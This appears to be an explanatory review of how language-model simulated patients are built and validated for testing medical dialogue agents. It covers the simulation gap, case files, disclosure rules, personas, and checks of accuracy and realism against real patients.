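# Validating language-model-simulated patients before clinical deployment

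## Simulated patients, real patients and how they can differ

A medical dialogue agent is an AI system that conducts a consultation by asking a person about symptoms and history over several turns, then giving a diagnosis, advice or a triage decision (a judgement of how urgently the person needs care and where). Validating such an agent means gathering evidence that it will do this well enough with its intended users. Exam questions provide only part of this evidence, because they include all the facts at the start, while in a consultation the agent has to ask for them. The test therefore needs a patient, and developers increasingly use a second language model to play that role.

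*From Dialogue to Diagnostic Hypotheses* (Mohammadi, Akrami Shamsabadi et al., 2026) describes an agent of this sort for psychiatry. One language model interviews the person, keeping private notes and choosing each question as the conversation unfolds. Another reads only the finished transcript and writes a report for an expert to check, with up to three ranked diagnoses, or none if the evidence is too weak. The team tested the system on simulated patients and on 101 adults. They built each simulated patient from a health record that included a psychiatrist's diagnosis, so they knew the right answer. They had no such answer for the adults, so two psychologists read the transcripts and judged which diagnosis, if any, the conversation supported. Both the agent and the psychologists could therefore miss a symptom that the interviewer never asked about.

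### Who plays the patient

A simulated patient is a language model instructed to play a patient. It works from a case file containing the symptoms, history and true diagnosis (though builders often hide the diagnosis from the model), and usually from a persona, which describes how the patient behaves, such as being forgetful, anxious or unsure of medical words. A patient actor is a person trained to portray a scripted case consistently. A volunteer is an untrained person who uses the agent on a scripted case that is not their own illness. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues) recruited 1,298 people to work through such cases. Of these, 997 had a language model to consult, and the rest, a control group, used whatever they would normally use at home. A real patient is someone seeking help for their own health problem, like the primary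 care patients who talked to Google's AMIE system in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026). Some studies' participants fit none of these definitions exactly. Mohammadi's 101 adults had signed up for research rather than come to a clinic for care, but they were not acting out a script.

Howard Barrows, a neurologist at the University of Southern California, introduced patient actors in 1963 under the name "programmed patients". *Standardized Patients in Medical Education* (Flanagan and Cummings, 2023) says the purpose was to let students practise without endangering anyone who was ill. Medical educators now call these people simulated or standardised patients, and a German committee's *Minimum standards and development perspectives for the use of simulated patients* avoids "patient actor" as too trivialising. However, calling the people patient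 actors leaves "simulated patient" free for the language model.

According to *Simulated patients in medical education*, educators value patient actors partly because they are flexibly available, present cases repeatably and predictably, and make it ethically acceptable to stage difficult scenarios. A language model offers much the same for far less labour. Harvard Medical School reports that CRAFT-MD, a test framework that uses AI agents in place of most of the human work, took 48 to 72 hours to process 10,000 conversations, plus 15 to 16 hours of expert review. Doing the same with people would take an estimated 500 hours of patient-playing and about 650 hours of expert evaluation, not counting recruitment.

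Because simulated patients cost little to run, they also allow study designs that would be hard to carry out with people. *PersonaChatBench* (2026) pairs each of 200 medical cases with five personas and a neutral version, which makes 1,200 conversations for every agent tested. Within each case, the clinical history stays fixed while the patient's manner of talking changes. Training needs even more conversations than testing, and in *ResidencyRL* (2026) the agent learns on simulated patients who range from cooperative and articulate to evasive.

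Privacy rules make recordings of real consultations hard to obtain, so *Human-Likeness is Multi-Dimensional* (2026) compares language-model patients with dialogue from patient actors, though it acknowledges that such dialogue is not a perfect gold standard. A validator who reads that a simulated patient is "close to human" should therefore check whether it was compared with real patients or actors.

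### The simulation gap

Fix an agent and a measure, for instance whether the diagnosis is right. Write S(Q) for the agent's expected score over the population of simulated patients and S(P) for its expected score over the population of real ones. The simulation gap is

G = S(Q) − S(P)

A positive gap means that the simulation overstates the agent's performance with real people. The definition requires the same measure for simulated and real patients, and published results often don't meet that condition. For example, Mohammadi's full system ranked the recorded diagnosis first in 60.5% of the 81 simulated cases held back from development. In interviews with people, it agreed with the psychologists 79.6% of the time on whether to propose any diagnosis. The difference of minus 19 points is meaningless because the two figures measure different things.

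*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) provides a cleaner measurement from outside medicine. The study took 165 airline and retail customer-service tasks, kept the agent fixed, and had 451 people play the customers in place of the usual language model. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people. With most general-purpose language models it succeeded more often, up to 77.8% of the time. With four models that other researchers had trained specially to imitate people, it succeeded less often than with people. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the models' difficulty with complicated role-playing instructions, so the lower success rates are not evidence of a tougher, more lifelike test. They also warn that their numbers may not carry over to clinical conversations. The human customers were role-playing too, as volunteers do in medical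 studies, so the comparison does not include people with a real problem to solve.

A gap arises from distribution shift: a difference between the patients in the test and the patients in use. It helps to write the probability of a whole consultation as a product:

Pr(person and illness) × Pr(what they say, given the person, the illness and the agent's questions) × Pr(what they do, given all that and the advice)

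Simulated and real patients can differ in any of these factors, and each needs a different remedy.

Medical researchers are most familiar with differences in which people and illnesses are included, because every clinical trial has to deal with them. These differences can change a score substantially even when the simulation method stays the same. Mohammadi's team found that their system ranked the right diagnosis first in 83.0% of the 53 simulated cases used during development, compared with 60.5% of the 81 held-out cases. Only 9 of the 53 development cases fell outside anxiety, obsessive-compulsive and mood disorders, compared with 44 of the held-out cases. The team thinks this broader mix may explain part of the drop, but some of it could equally come from having tuned the system on the development cases.

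Most research on simulated patients addresses how a person with a given illness talks and what they disclose. *VeriSim* (Mansouri, Marvania and colleagues, 2026) describes the case of a 45-year-old woman with a heart attack. The agent reached the right diagnosis in six turns with an idealized simulated patient, but got it wrong after fourteen when the patient had the same illness but a poor memory, little medical vocabulary and some reluctance to disclose. Real patients have other reasons to leave things out, including that they are talking to a machine. The University of Würzburg's *Medical Information Provided to AI Is Often Incomplete* (2026) reports an experiment in which 500 people described headaches or flu-like symptoms, believing that either a doctor or a chatbot would read their descriptions. Descriptions for the chatbot were less useful for judging urgency and somewhat shorter (228.7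 characters on average against 255.6), and the loss of quality appeared even among people who had the symptoms at the time. A simulated patient that perfectly copied how people talk to doctors in clinic transcripts would therefore probably still be too forthcoming for testing a machine.

What a patient does with advice affects an evaluation only if the score covers it. An agent scored only on its diagnosis is scored before the patient acts. If the score depends on whether the patient went to hospital in time, a correct recommendation that the patient ignores counts as a failure. Bean and colleagues found that volunteers often left a model's correct suggestions out of their own final answers. Talking to a chatbot may also change how people respond to advice from others. *Directional AI Advice* (2026) found that patients who had access to a chatbot before seeing a physician said they intended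 to comply less with the physician's advice, although the physicians found them better prepared. The sample was fairly small and the result concerns only stated intentions, but a transcript of the chatbot conversation would not reveal this outcome.

### An invented example

Suppose an agent diagnoses correctly in 90% of cases when the patient volunteers the key symptom and in 50% when the patient does not. These numbers are made up. If a share p of patients volunteers the symptom, the agent's expected score is

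S = 0.90p + 0.50(1 − p)

Simulated patients volunteer it 80% of the time, so the agent scores 0.72 + 0.10, or 82%. Real patients volunteer it 45% of the time, and the score is 0.405 + 0.275, or 68%. The agent has not changed, and neither have the illnesses. The gap of 14 points comes wholly from disclosure, and it factors neatly:

G = (0.90 − 0.50) × (0.80 − 0.45) = 0.14

One bracket is how much the agent depends on being told about the symptom, and the other is how much the two groups of patients differ. There is a gap only if both are nonzero. An agent that asks about the symptom outright might reach 88% even when no patient volunteers it. With the same two groups of patients, its gap would be 0.02 × 0.35, which is less than one percentage point. The simulation gap therefore depends on the agent as well as the simulated patients, so a validator cannot look it up for the simulated patients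 alone.

The product also shows why the most visible difference may not matter most. In Zhou's customer-service study, 29% of people's turns were short, against 1% of those from GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, which anyone reading the transcripts would notice. But if an agent copes equally well with long and short messages, that difference adds nothing to the gap, while a much subtler difference in who mentions chest pain could add a great deal. Differences can also cancel out. Simulated patients who disclose too much and also have unusually difficult illnesses may produce a gap near zero, but the differences will no longer cancel when the agent moves to a clinic with a different mix of cases.

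### Four questions to keep apart

People who call a simulated patient "realistic" or "validated" may have any of four things in mind:

1. Accuracy: is each reply true to the case file?
2. Realism: does each conversation seem real to someone who knows patients?
3. Variation: do the patients, taken together, vary as real ones do?
4. Prediction: do scores with simulated patients predict scores with people?

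A simulated patient's good performance in one respect is poor evidence of its performance in another. In Mohammadi's study, two psychology experts interviewed patients that a language model played directly from the clinical record. They found unsupported facts in only 2 of 30 interviews but excessive disclosure in 11.

Simulated patients can each seem plausible but vary too little as a group, a fault that appears only when someone compares many transcripts. *The Average Patient* (2026) compares the questionnaire answers of 17 language models playing psychiatric patients with those of real respondents who had the same total score. The models' answers varied 1.5 to 11 times less. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (Mehri, Laban and colleagues, 2026), which studies coding and writing tasks, distinguishes simulated behaviour that real users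 rarely show from real behaviour that the simulation lacks. Expert raters who read one conversation at a time have some chance of catching the first problem but not the second, because the missing behaviour isn't in any transcript they read.

Making a simulated patient more realistic does not reliably make it better at predicting how an agent will perform with real patients. In a small trial of one model on 50 tasks, Zhou and colleagues rewrote a simulated customer's instructions using what they had learned about people. Some features of its behaviour became more like those of people, but the average mismatch between simulated and human success rates, across groups of tasks of similar difficulty, grew from 0.18 to 0.29. In principle, an unrealistic simulated patient could also predict well, provided its unrealistic features did not affect the agent. A validator can study accuracy, realism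 and variation without running the agent with people, but someone has to run it with people and compare the results to check prediction.

### What the score is for

How close the match must be depends on what a developer wants from the simulated score.

Simulated patients need the least realism when they are used to find an agent's failures. If an agent misses a heart attack because the simulated patient was vague about when the pain began, the developer has learned something, whether one in three real patients is that vague or one in three hundred. The simulated patient must still talk as some real person could, and its replies must match the case file, or the mistake may be the simulated patient's rather than the agent's. A search that finds no failures is weak evidence that the agent has none, because the simulated patients may lack the behaviour that would have exposed them.

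To rank agents, developers also need to know whether the gap between simulated and real performance differs between agents. If every agent has the same gap, even a large one leaves the order unchanged. The order changes if the leader's gap exceeds a rival's by more than its lead in simulation. Suppose the invented agent above, which scores 82% in simulation and 68% with real patients, has a rival that is right in 80% of cases whether or not the patient volunteers the symptom. The rival trails by two points in simulation but leads by twelve with real patients. The order flips once fewer than 75% of patients volunteer the symptom. Developers should be most wary when one of the agents was trained on the same simulated patients used to judge it, since it may have learned to rely on their habits. Zhou and colleagues sensibly suggest comparing agents broadly in simulation, having people repeat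 a smaller set of easy and hard tasks from each domain, and reporting whether the ranking holds.

Estimating a failure rate is the most demanding use of simulated patients, because everything that affects the score has to occur as often as it does in real patients. Mansouri and colleagues found that communication problems cut diagnostic accuracy by 15 to 25 percentage points across seven language models. They gave each simulated patient two such problems, at severities they had chosen. With only one problem, accuracy fell by 9.7 points. The result is good evidence that these models are fragile, but it does not give the error rate of any particular clinic, because its patients will have their own mix of problems.

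Sometimes a validator can correct the estimate. In the invented example, someone who had measured that real patients volunteer the key symptom 45% of the time could reweight the simulated conversations and arrive at 68% without testing the agent on real patients. This works only if the validator knows which behaviour matters, and if the agent is as accurate with simulated patients as with real ones, both among those who volunteer the symptom and among those who do not. Estimates of rare harms are very sensitive to differences in patient behaviour. If an agent does harm only when a patient conceals an overdose, and simulated patients conceal it half as often as real ones do, the estimated rate of harm will be half the true rate.

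## Building a simulated patient from case facts, disclosure rules and a persona

The design of a simulated patient determines much of what a test can find. The developer assembles a case file, instructs a language model to play the patient, sets a disclosure rule (which facts the patient volunteers and which it gives only when asked) and describes a persona. The developer also chooses whether to use one model working from a written prompt, several models that share the job, or a model trained for the role.

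### The case file

Developers take case files from exam questions or hospital records, or have a language model write them.

Exam questions were a convenient first source of cases because each has a correct answer. AgentClinic, a test environment from 2024, takes some of its cases from MedQA, a collection of US medical licensing questions. But an exam writer has selected the relevant facts and put them in medical language, often alongside test results that no patient could report. The questions also leave out other details about the patient, such as an unrelated ache that a real patient might mention first.

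For *PatientSim*, Kyung, Chung and colleagues (2025) built 170 case files from a Boston hospital's emergency records. Each file has 24 items, including symptoms, medicines, occupation and the final diagnosis. The team chose five illnesses that a doctor could plausibly tell apart by talking alone: heart attack, pneumonia, urinary tract infection, intestinal obstruction and stroke. They avoided finer distinctions that conversation cannot settle, such as heart attack versus angina.

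To get clean cases, they excluded visits with more than one diagnosis code and records whose complaint or history mentioned coma, altered mental status, slurred speech or aphasia (loss of language). Excluding speech problems makes sense in a study that varies patients' command of English, but slurred speech is a classic sign of stroke, and 29 of the 170 patients had strokes. They also had a language model rate how well each history fitted its diagnosis from 1 to 5, and dropped cases rated below 3. This catches clerical errors, but it also removes patients with atypical symptoms, who are probably the hardest for an agent.

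Requiring a known disease shrinks the pool further. Won, Kook and Jo (2026) found in *Think Like a Doctor* that only 20,672 of 50,289 profiles from the same emergency department had a diagnosis that named a disease. The others had labels such as abdominal pain or fainting, so they could be used to test triage but not to score the agent on naming the disease. Another limit is that records contain what a clinician wrote down after asking questions, and often omit the patient's own first attempt to describe the problem.

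*ResidencyRL* uses Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro to write about 57,000 cases instead of taking them from archives. The pipeline first samples a person, with an age drawn from US figures on telehealth use, and one of 81 presenting complaints. The model then writes the history, medicines, true diagnosis and a ranked list of alternatives, using links between symptoms and diseases from DDXPlus, a dataset for automatic diagnosis. Each case is then checked and accepted, corrected or rejected, and software removes near-duplicates.

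Generating cases with Gemini 3.1 Pro gives the developer as many as they like without risking any real person's privacy. However, the same model also checks the cases, so an error about how a disease presents could get through both stages. The case mix is also artificial, because the pipeline samples complaints uniformly, which makes a request for emergency contraception as likely as a cough.

Unlike archived cases, generated cases can also specify which question matters. *ResidencyRL* has 5,000 cases designed to train history-taking. Each specifies a hidden fact, the question that should bring it out, and the diagnoses an agent would consider with and without it. The hidden fact might be a trip to a region with malaria, or that a severe headache began suddenly, which points to bleeding around the brain instead of migraine.

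### The instruction

CRAFT-MD and AgentClinic are early examples of minimal instruction. They essentially told the model to play a patient, use lay language and invent nothing. Lay language replaced the exam writer's vocabulary, and the ban on invention kept the case consistent with its correct answer. Even these simple patients could reveal when an agent settled on a diagnosis before asking enough questions. But the instructions left the patient's manner mostly to the model. *ResidencyRL* describes earlier simulators as cooperative, whereas real patients play down symptoms, withhold history and resist recommendations.

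Instructions have since grown longer. Kyung and colleagues' prompt contains the case file, a persona description, 13 guidelines on behaviour, a closing reminder of the persona and a limit of three sentences per reply (eight for talkative patients). It also includes the true diagnosis, to indicate how ill the patient is, along with an instruction not to reveal the diagnosis. This is risky because one careless hint could give the agent the answer. *ResidencyRL* guards against a related leak by hiding the agent's private reasoning and submitted diagnoses from the simulated patient, so the patient cannot accidentally confirm a guess.

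No case file covers every question an agent might ask, so the developer also needs to decide how the simulated patient responds when the file has no answer. According to Kyung and colleagues, some earlier simulated patients answered "I don't know", while AgentClinic and others assumed that any missing test result was normal. With the first approach, the agent learns nothing from questions that nobody foresaw. The second can mislead the agent, because the real result might have been abnormal.

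When Llama 3.3 70B, the open model they chose, played their own simulated patient, about 39% of the sentences that conveyed information included something absent from the case file. Four clinicians rated the plausibility of these sentences at 3.91 out of 4 on average. That is probably good enough for teaching students. It is more of a problem for testing an agent, because a plausible answer can still favour the wrong diagnosis, and two agents that ask the same question may get different answers.

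Won and colleagues, who adapted PatientSim for their own tests, went back to having the patient express uncertainty when the case file has no answer. Three annotators checked 265 replies and found that only 0.75% contradicted the file. A reasonable compromise is to invent the likely facts beforehand. Kyung and colleagues used a model to fill gaps in the records, such as occupation, exercise and smoking, before any conversation began. These details are still fictional, but they are the same for every agent.

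### The disclosure rule

A case from *ResidencyRL* shows how much can depend on a single rule. The patient, Wendi, is a 33-year-old office administrator whose lips have been swelling since late last night. She suspects an allergic reaction, but she has no hives or itching and has not eaten anything new. Two weeks ago she started taking lisinopril for mild high blood pressure. The correct diagnosis is angioedema caused by lisinopril, a swelling beneath the skin that becomes dangerous if it reaches the airway. Lisinopril is an ACE inhibitor, a class of blood pressure drug that can have this effect.

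The case file makes some of these facts harder to get than others:

| Fact | What brings it out |
|---|---|
| Her lips are swollen | Asking what is wrong |
| She takes "a blood pressure pill" | Asking what medicines she takes |
| The pill is lisinopril | Asking for the name or class of the blood pressure drug |

The instruction rules out shortcuts to the last fact. Asking whether there is anything else the doctor should know does not count.

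In the published conversation, the agent first checks for danger signs, asking about breathing and then about the tongue and swallowing. Wendi reports no trouble with any of them. The agent learns that the swelling came on suddenly, affects both lips and does not itch. It then asks about prescription medicines, specifically mentioning blood pressure drugs, and Wendi replies, as the rule requires, that she takes a blood pressure pill.

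The agent asks for the exact name of the blood pressure drug, and Wendi replies that it is lisinopril, an ACE inhibitor, and that she has taken it for about two weeks. Without the name, the agent might well have suspected an ACE inhibitor, but it could not have ruled out other classes of blood pressure drug, and an allergy would have remained a serious possibility. After further questions about painkillers, allergies and dental work, the agent submits the correct diagnosis, with a plan to stop the drug immediately and send her to an emergency department that can monitor her airway.

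The rule turns the case into a test of one follow-up question. Suppose an agent asks for the drug's name in a share a of its consultations. With Wendi it learns the name in exactly that share, because she never volunteers it and always knows it. Real patients are less uniform. If a share v of them name the drug unprompted, and a share k of the rest can name it when asked, the agent learns the name in this share of consultations:

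v + (1 − v) × a × k

With invented values of a = 0.80 and v = 0.30, if everyone knows the name of their drug (k = 1), the agent learns it from 86% of real patients, compared with 80% in simulation, so the simulation makes the agent look worse than it is. If k is 0.70, the agent learns the name from only 69% of real patients, and the simulation makes it look better than it is. Wendi's rule is a sensible way to teach an agent to ask, but estimating an error rate from such cases would require measuring v and k in real patients.

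The conversation also shows that a model may not follow its instructions exactly. *ResidencyRL* tells its patients to answer only the first of several questions asked together, yet Wendi gives both the name of the drug and how long she has taken it. Later the agent asks whether she smokes, drinks or uses recreational drugs. She answers "No, nothing else", although according to her case file she drinks on weekends. Her reply would fit an earlier question about other medical conditions, which she had skipped. Neither error affects this diagnosis, but the second would matter if the diagnosis depended on alcohol use.

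Other builders let the model decide when to disclose each fact. Kyung and colleagues tell it to reveal details gradually and not to share everything unasked. Won and colleagues found that patients built this way often still gave enough detail for a diagnosis, so they told the model to be vague about where a symptom is, what it feels like, when it began, how long it lasts and what makes it better or worse.

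Three physicians then compared the two versions in 41 conversations that were identical up to the last reply. They preferred the vaguer patient in 46.3% of cases and the original in 24.4%, and rated the rest as comparable. This is weak support for vagueness, because the physicians agreed with one another little more than chance would predict. Two physicians who read ten whole conversations found the vagueness plausible, but they also noticed symptoms that appeared abruptly near the end and patients who offered their own diagnosis.

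A loose rule like this probably makes conversation more natural, but an explicit trigger lets a validator tell why an agent failed. If an agent misses Wendi's diagnosis, the transcript shows whether it asked for the drug's name. When the model decides what to hold back, the agent may have missed the diagnosis because it didn't ask or because the simulated patient didn't answer properly.

### The persona

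Kyung and colleagues describe a patient's behaviour on four axes:

- **Personality:** neutral, impatient, overanxious, distrustful, overly positive or verbose.
- **Language proficiency:** basic, intermediate or advanced English.
- **Recall of medical history:** high or low.
- **Confusion:** normal or high.

Six personalities, three levels of English and two levels of recall give 36 combinations for patients who are thinking clearly. The 37th persona is a highly confused patient. This patient always has a neutral personality, intermediate English and good recall, so that confusion does not get mixed up with impatience or poor English.

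Each persona setting is a short set of instructions for how the patient behaves. The distrustful patient doubts the doctor's knowledge and may cite friends or websites to contradict it. The overly positive patient plays down symptoms even when they are serious. The instructions for a patient with basic English include sample lists of words the patient does and does not understand, and require the patient to keep asking for clarification until the question is simple enough. The confused patient gives unrelated answers at first and becomes clearer over several turns if the doctor is reassuring.

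The team tried eight language models as the patient, with GPT-4o mini playing the doctor and Gemini 2.5 Flash judging the results. Llama 3.3 70B stayed in persona best, averaging 3.68 on a four-point scale. Most of the models had trouble acting impatient or distrustful, and the team suspects that safety training discourages them from being unpleasant. Four general practitioners then held 108 conversations of 10 to 15 minutes each with the Llama patient and rated it 3.89 out of 4 on average across six criteria.

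The clinicians had read each persona description beforehand, and on four of the criteria they rated whether the patient matched it. A distrustful patient could score well on these by being recognisably distrustful. Another criterion was whether the chatbot would be useful for teaching. Only one was whether the patient communicated like a real emergency patient, and the clinicians had to judge this from experience, without recordings of real patients for comparison. The high average is therefore mainly evidence that the model can portray the persona it is given.

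The factual check has a similar limit, because it covered only patients with a neutral personality, intermediate English, good recall and no confusion. On 52 other case files, Gemini judged that 98.1% of Llama's statements on matters covered by the file agreed with it. The result is little evidence of how accurately Llama would play a distrustful patient with a poor memory. That persona calls for some departures from the file, and Llama might make others by mistake.

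*ResidencyRL* starts each persona with the Big Five personality traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. It samples each trait from a population distribution adjusted for age and sex. Highly neurotic patients amplify their symptoms, disagreeable ones challenge the clinician, and those low in conscientiousness tend not to follow advice. A conversation effort score from 1 to 5, derived from the traits, controls how long and how grammatical the replies are. Health literacy controls the vocabulary, so one patient says "atenolol 50 mg" and another says "the little white heart pill". One patient, Wendi, has an agreeableness of 100, an extraversion of 25 and an effort score of 2, which makes her polite but terse.

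Kyung and colleagues considered the Big Five but rejected it because such broad traits affect a consultation only indirectly. Their objection is reasonable. Even if the trait scores match the population, a developer must specify, or a model must generate, the degree to which a given level of neuroticism exaggerates a pain, and population figures do not help with that. Their own persona settings are easier to recognise in a conversation, but they assigned the personas to case files at random, so the frequencies are not those of an emergency department either.

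Before each reply, the model playing a *ResidencyRL* patient picks out the questions in the agent's message, consults the case, drafts an answer and checks the draft against eleven failure modes. These include leaking its own reasoning, being physiologically inconsistent, knowing more than the patient plausibly could, mixing topics and being too cooperative. The model does all of this in a single call, so it is checking its own work, and it missed Wendi's apparent denial of alcohol.

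*ResidencyRL* also reports that clinicians judged 99 of 100 encounters realistic, but those encounters used a different set of patients. Clinicians designed the cases, then talked to a simulated patient themselves to establish the history, order of disclosure and behaviour that later conversations would reproduce. The rating is encouraging for this more laborious method, but it does not cover mass-produced patients like Wendi.

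### Prompting, cooperating models and fine-tuning

The patients described so far all rely on prompting, in which the developer writes instructions and leaves the model unchanged. Prompts are easy to revise, and anyone judging the test can read them. But one model has to retain the facts, follow the disclosure rule, stay in character and sound natural all at once.

*A Large Language Model–Powered Multiagent Framework Emulating Standardized Patients* (2026) divides this work into five parts, each of which calls a language model. One part turns a teacher's requirements into a personality, another finds the relevant facts in the case file, and a third classifies the question and picks a way of responding. A fourth writes the reply, and a fifth checks it. The team compared the five-part system with a single prompted model, using Qwen3-32B for both. Five physicians rated the replies on dental cases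 without knowing which system had produced them.

The five-part patient gave fewer misleading replies than the single model (1.28% against 4.72%). Misleading replies were medically inaccurate ones based on information from outside the case file. The five-part patient was no more accurate overall (96.15% against 97.44%, a difference that could be chance). Both scored close to the maximum for role-playing (39.67 and 38.83 out of 40), which left little room for a difference. Dividing the work made replies slower, though about three seconds is tolerable in conversation. The five-part patient still tended to overreact to leading questions.

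Splitting the job may also slow down disclosure. When a simulated doctor kept asking questions until it had collected all the facts, conversations averaged 13 turns with the five-part patient and 7.5 with the single model. But the five-part design averaged only 6.3 turns when it ran on another model, DeepSeek-V3, so the design does not guarantee slower disclosure.

The team acknowledges that the comparison is flawed because the five-part system expanded the teacher's requirements into a detailed personality, including defence mechanisms, while the single model received only the requirements. Better prompting could therefore explain part of the improvement. The richer personality may also be a drawback when testing an agent. When asked whether the gums bled heavily, the single model described a little blood after brushing. The five-part patient added a question, "could this be some kind of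 inflammation?" That question gives an agent under test a hint, though it would let a student practise reassurance.

Fine-tuning changes the model itself by training it further on examples. If the examples are real dialogue, the model could in principle pick up habits that nobody thinks to put in a prompt, such as how briefly people answer. There is little evidence on fine-tuned simulated patients, and the most direct comparison comes from counselling. *PatientHub* (Sabour, Ng and Huang, 2026) brings 16 simulated patients into one piece of software. Only one of them, Eeyore, is fine-tuned. Its developers trained it with expert guidance to play people with depression.

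Sabour and colleagues gave several simulated patients the same 50 personas and had another language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, score the conversations out of 5. With a competent therapist, Eeyore scored 3.80 for consistency with its facts, close to the 3.94 of PATIENT-Ψ, which uses a single prompted model. Eeyore scored lower than PATIENT-Ψ on emotional depth (2.64 against 3.28), and its replies averaged 15 tokens (words or pieces of words) against 86. MindVoyager, which uses several cooperating models, scored highest for naturalness, at 3.92. But when the therapist was deliberately dismissive, MindVoyager's factual consistency fell from 3.72 to 2.72, the lowest of the group. A MindVoyager session with the competent therapist cost 11 cents, about twice as much as one with PATIENT-Ψ. Eeyore ran on the team's own hardware with no fee per session.

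We can't tell from these scores which method is most authentic. Eeyore runs on a much smaller model than GPT-4o, which the others used, and its personas had to be converted from another format. Sabour and colleagues treat the realism scores as illustrative, because language-model judges sometimes reverse experts' rankings and may be influenced by the length of a reply. Eeyore's terseness could even be a strength, since the people in Zhou and colleagues' customer-service study were often terse too.

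But the specially trained models in that study had trouble following role-playing instructions, and a model that named lisinopril unasked would ruin Wendi's case even if it talked exactly like a patient. Given the Würzburg results, a model trained on recordings of clinic visits would probably also disclose too much to a chatbot. A developer could use a prompted model to decide what the patient may disclose and a fine-tuned model to put it into words, but someone would then have to check that the fine-tuned model had not added or dropped a fact.

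## Checking single conversations for accuracy and realism

Checking a simulated patient's accuracy means comparing its replies with the case file, one statement at a time, to find facts it has added, dropped or changed. Large test runs produce too many statements for clinicians to read, so developers tend to have people check a sample, then use a language model to judge the rest if its judgments on the sample agree well enough with theirs.

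### Agreement with the case file

*A Patient Simulation Framework for Risk Assessment of Conversational Healthcare AI* (Shawon, Irbaz and colleagues, 2026) reports an unusually careful check of this kind. The researchers were testing a decision aid that interviews people with depression and recommends an antidepressant. GPT-4.1 played the patients and tagged the words that expressed each fact from the case file. Software removed the tags before the decision aid saw the reply, but the checkers used them as a list of what to verify.

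Two annotators, a registered nurse and a psychology graduate, labelled each tagged fact as accurate, inaccurate or, if it had no basis in the file, unsupported. They accepted everyday wording, so "happy pills" counted as accurate for Prozac. They labelled 1,786 medical concepts in 100 conversations, and Claude Opus 4.6 labelled the same ones.

Nearly all the facts were right, so an annotator who marked everything accurate without reading it would have agreed with a careful colleague most of the time. The team therefore introduced errors by replacing 292 of the concepts with closely related ones. For example, hypertension became prehypertension, and diabetes became prediabetes. The table gives the agreement as Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

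| Who is compared | All 1,786 concepts | The 292 altered concepts |
|---|---|---|
| The two annotators | 0.73 | 0.30 |
| The model judge and the annotators | 0.78 | 0.24 |

Shawon and colleagues attribute the fall to how close the substitutes were to the original facts, especially once the patient put them into everyday words. Someone who says "my sugar runs a bit high" could have diabetes or prediabetes. The published scores imply that, on average, each annotator accepted about a fifth of the altered facts as accurate. A model judge and people can therefore agree well because both miss the same errors. Some of these errors could matter for the decision aid, since one substitution changed moderate depression to mild.

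The judge then labeled 8,210 concepts from all 500 conversations and found 96.6% accurate, 1.1% inaccurate and 2.3% unsupported. These figures probably overstate accuracy, because in the sample that people also checked, the judge found only 76 unsupported statements while the annotators found 109. Most of these statements were passing mentions of medicines such as ibuprofen, which seem harmless but matter when an agent has to check for drug interactions.

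An error rate per statement also looks better than a rate per conversation. If errors were scattered at random, with about 16 concepts in each conversation, about 43% of conversations would contain at least one error. The real share is probably lower because the errors cluster. At the same level of health literacy, 10.0% of distracted patients' statements were unsupported, compared with 0.4% of cooperative patients' statements. A validator who checks only cooperative patients, as Kyung and colleagues did, may therefore miss most of the unsupported statements.

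Mansouri and colleagues report a kappa of 0.87 for agreement between a model judge and people on whether their simulated patients kept to the facts. The results with planted errors are a reason to ask how subtle the errors in this comparison were.

Some contradictions appear only when transcripts are compared. *Clinician-Grounded Quality Assurance for AI-Assisted Psychiatric Intake* (2026) reports 16 interviews in which the simulated patients kept to their case files on 18 of 20 yes-or-no items. On one of the other two, a patient described past psychotherapy in one session and denied it in two others. The case file didn't mention psychotherapy, so no single session contradicted the file. Accuracy also didn't guarantee realism. Of the six clinicians who rated the patients, four found them moderately realistic and only one found them very realistic.

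### Expert ratings and Turing-style tests

Expert raters usually fill in a form. On the one that Mohammadi and colleagues use, raters judge whether the patient sounds like a patient and not like a clinician or a case summary, whether the patient's hesitation and emotion suit the topic, and whether the patient reveals information at a believable pace.

The wording of such forms determines what a high score means. *Human or LLM as Standardized Patients?* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses eight criteria developed with clinical experts, including understanding the doctor's question, answering it fully, never contradicting oneself, and staying cooperative and stable in manner. The paper's best system scored 96.98 out of 100, against 97.33 for patient actors' dialogue from training manuals. That is a good result for teaching, where students need a consistent patient. But a real patient who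 misunderstood a question, gave half an answer and corrected it later would lose marks on several criteria, so a high score is poor evidence that the system resembles real patients.

In a Turing-style test, judges read human and simulated dialogue and guess which is which, so they at least have human dialogue for comparison. In *Can You Spot the Virtual Patient (VP)?*, Hosseinpourkhoshkbari, Muttreja and colleagues (2026) started with 44 transcripts of interviews about respiratory illness. They wrote a case file from each transcript, gave it to GPT-4o, and asked the model the original doctor's questions in order. Two clinical educators then coded 1,094 exchanges from 21 of the new conversations. The educators judged 96.6% of the replies accurate and appropriate, and found false or misleading information in 2.8%.

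Next, 50 psychology undergraduates each judged 20 pieces of dialogue, half of which came from humans. Half of the students received a hint that a computer tends to be more formal and avoid fillers such as "um", and sometimes writes longer replies.

| Students | Human dialogue identified | Simulated dialogue identified | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the hint | 77.8% | 32.2% | 55.0% |
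| With the hint | 84.6% | 51.7% | 68.3% |

Across both groups, the students correctly identified 81% of the human dialogue and 42% of the simulated dialogue. Hosseinpourkhoshkbari and colleagues note that 42% is below the 50% expected from guessing, and conclude that the simulated patients pass the Turing test. But the low figure partly reflects the students' tendency to answer "human". Without the hint, they gave that answer for 78% of the human dialogue and 68% of the simulated dialogue. This 10-point difference is a better measure of how well they could tell the two apart. With the hint, the difference rose to 36 points, which suggests that the simulated dialogue contained signs students could recognize when they knew what to look for.

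The "real patients" in the abstract were resident doctors playing patients for senior medical students in Canada. The test therefore shows that psychology undergraduates have trouble telling GPT-4o from doctors who are acting. Judges who know the people they are judging may do much better. In the *Individual Turing Test* (2026), strangers chose some language models' replies at least as often as a person's real ones, but the person's acquaintances chose the real ones most often. Clinicians who see respiratory patients every day would be more suitable judges than psychology students, though they might still miss a subtle difference.

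Counting words revealed differences that the students often missed. GPT-4o used a more varied vocabulary than the human speakers and fewer interjections such as "oh" and "hmm". It also tended to say too much where the human had been brief, and too little where the human had talked at length.

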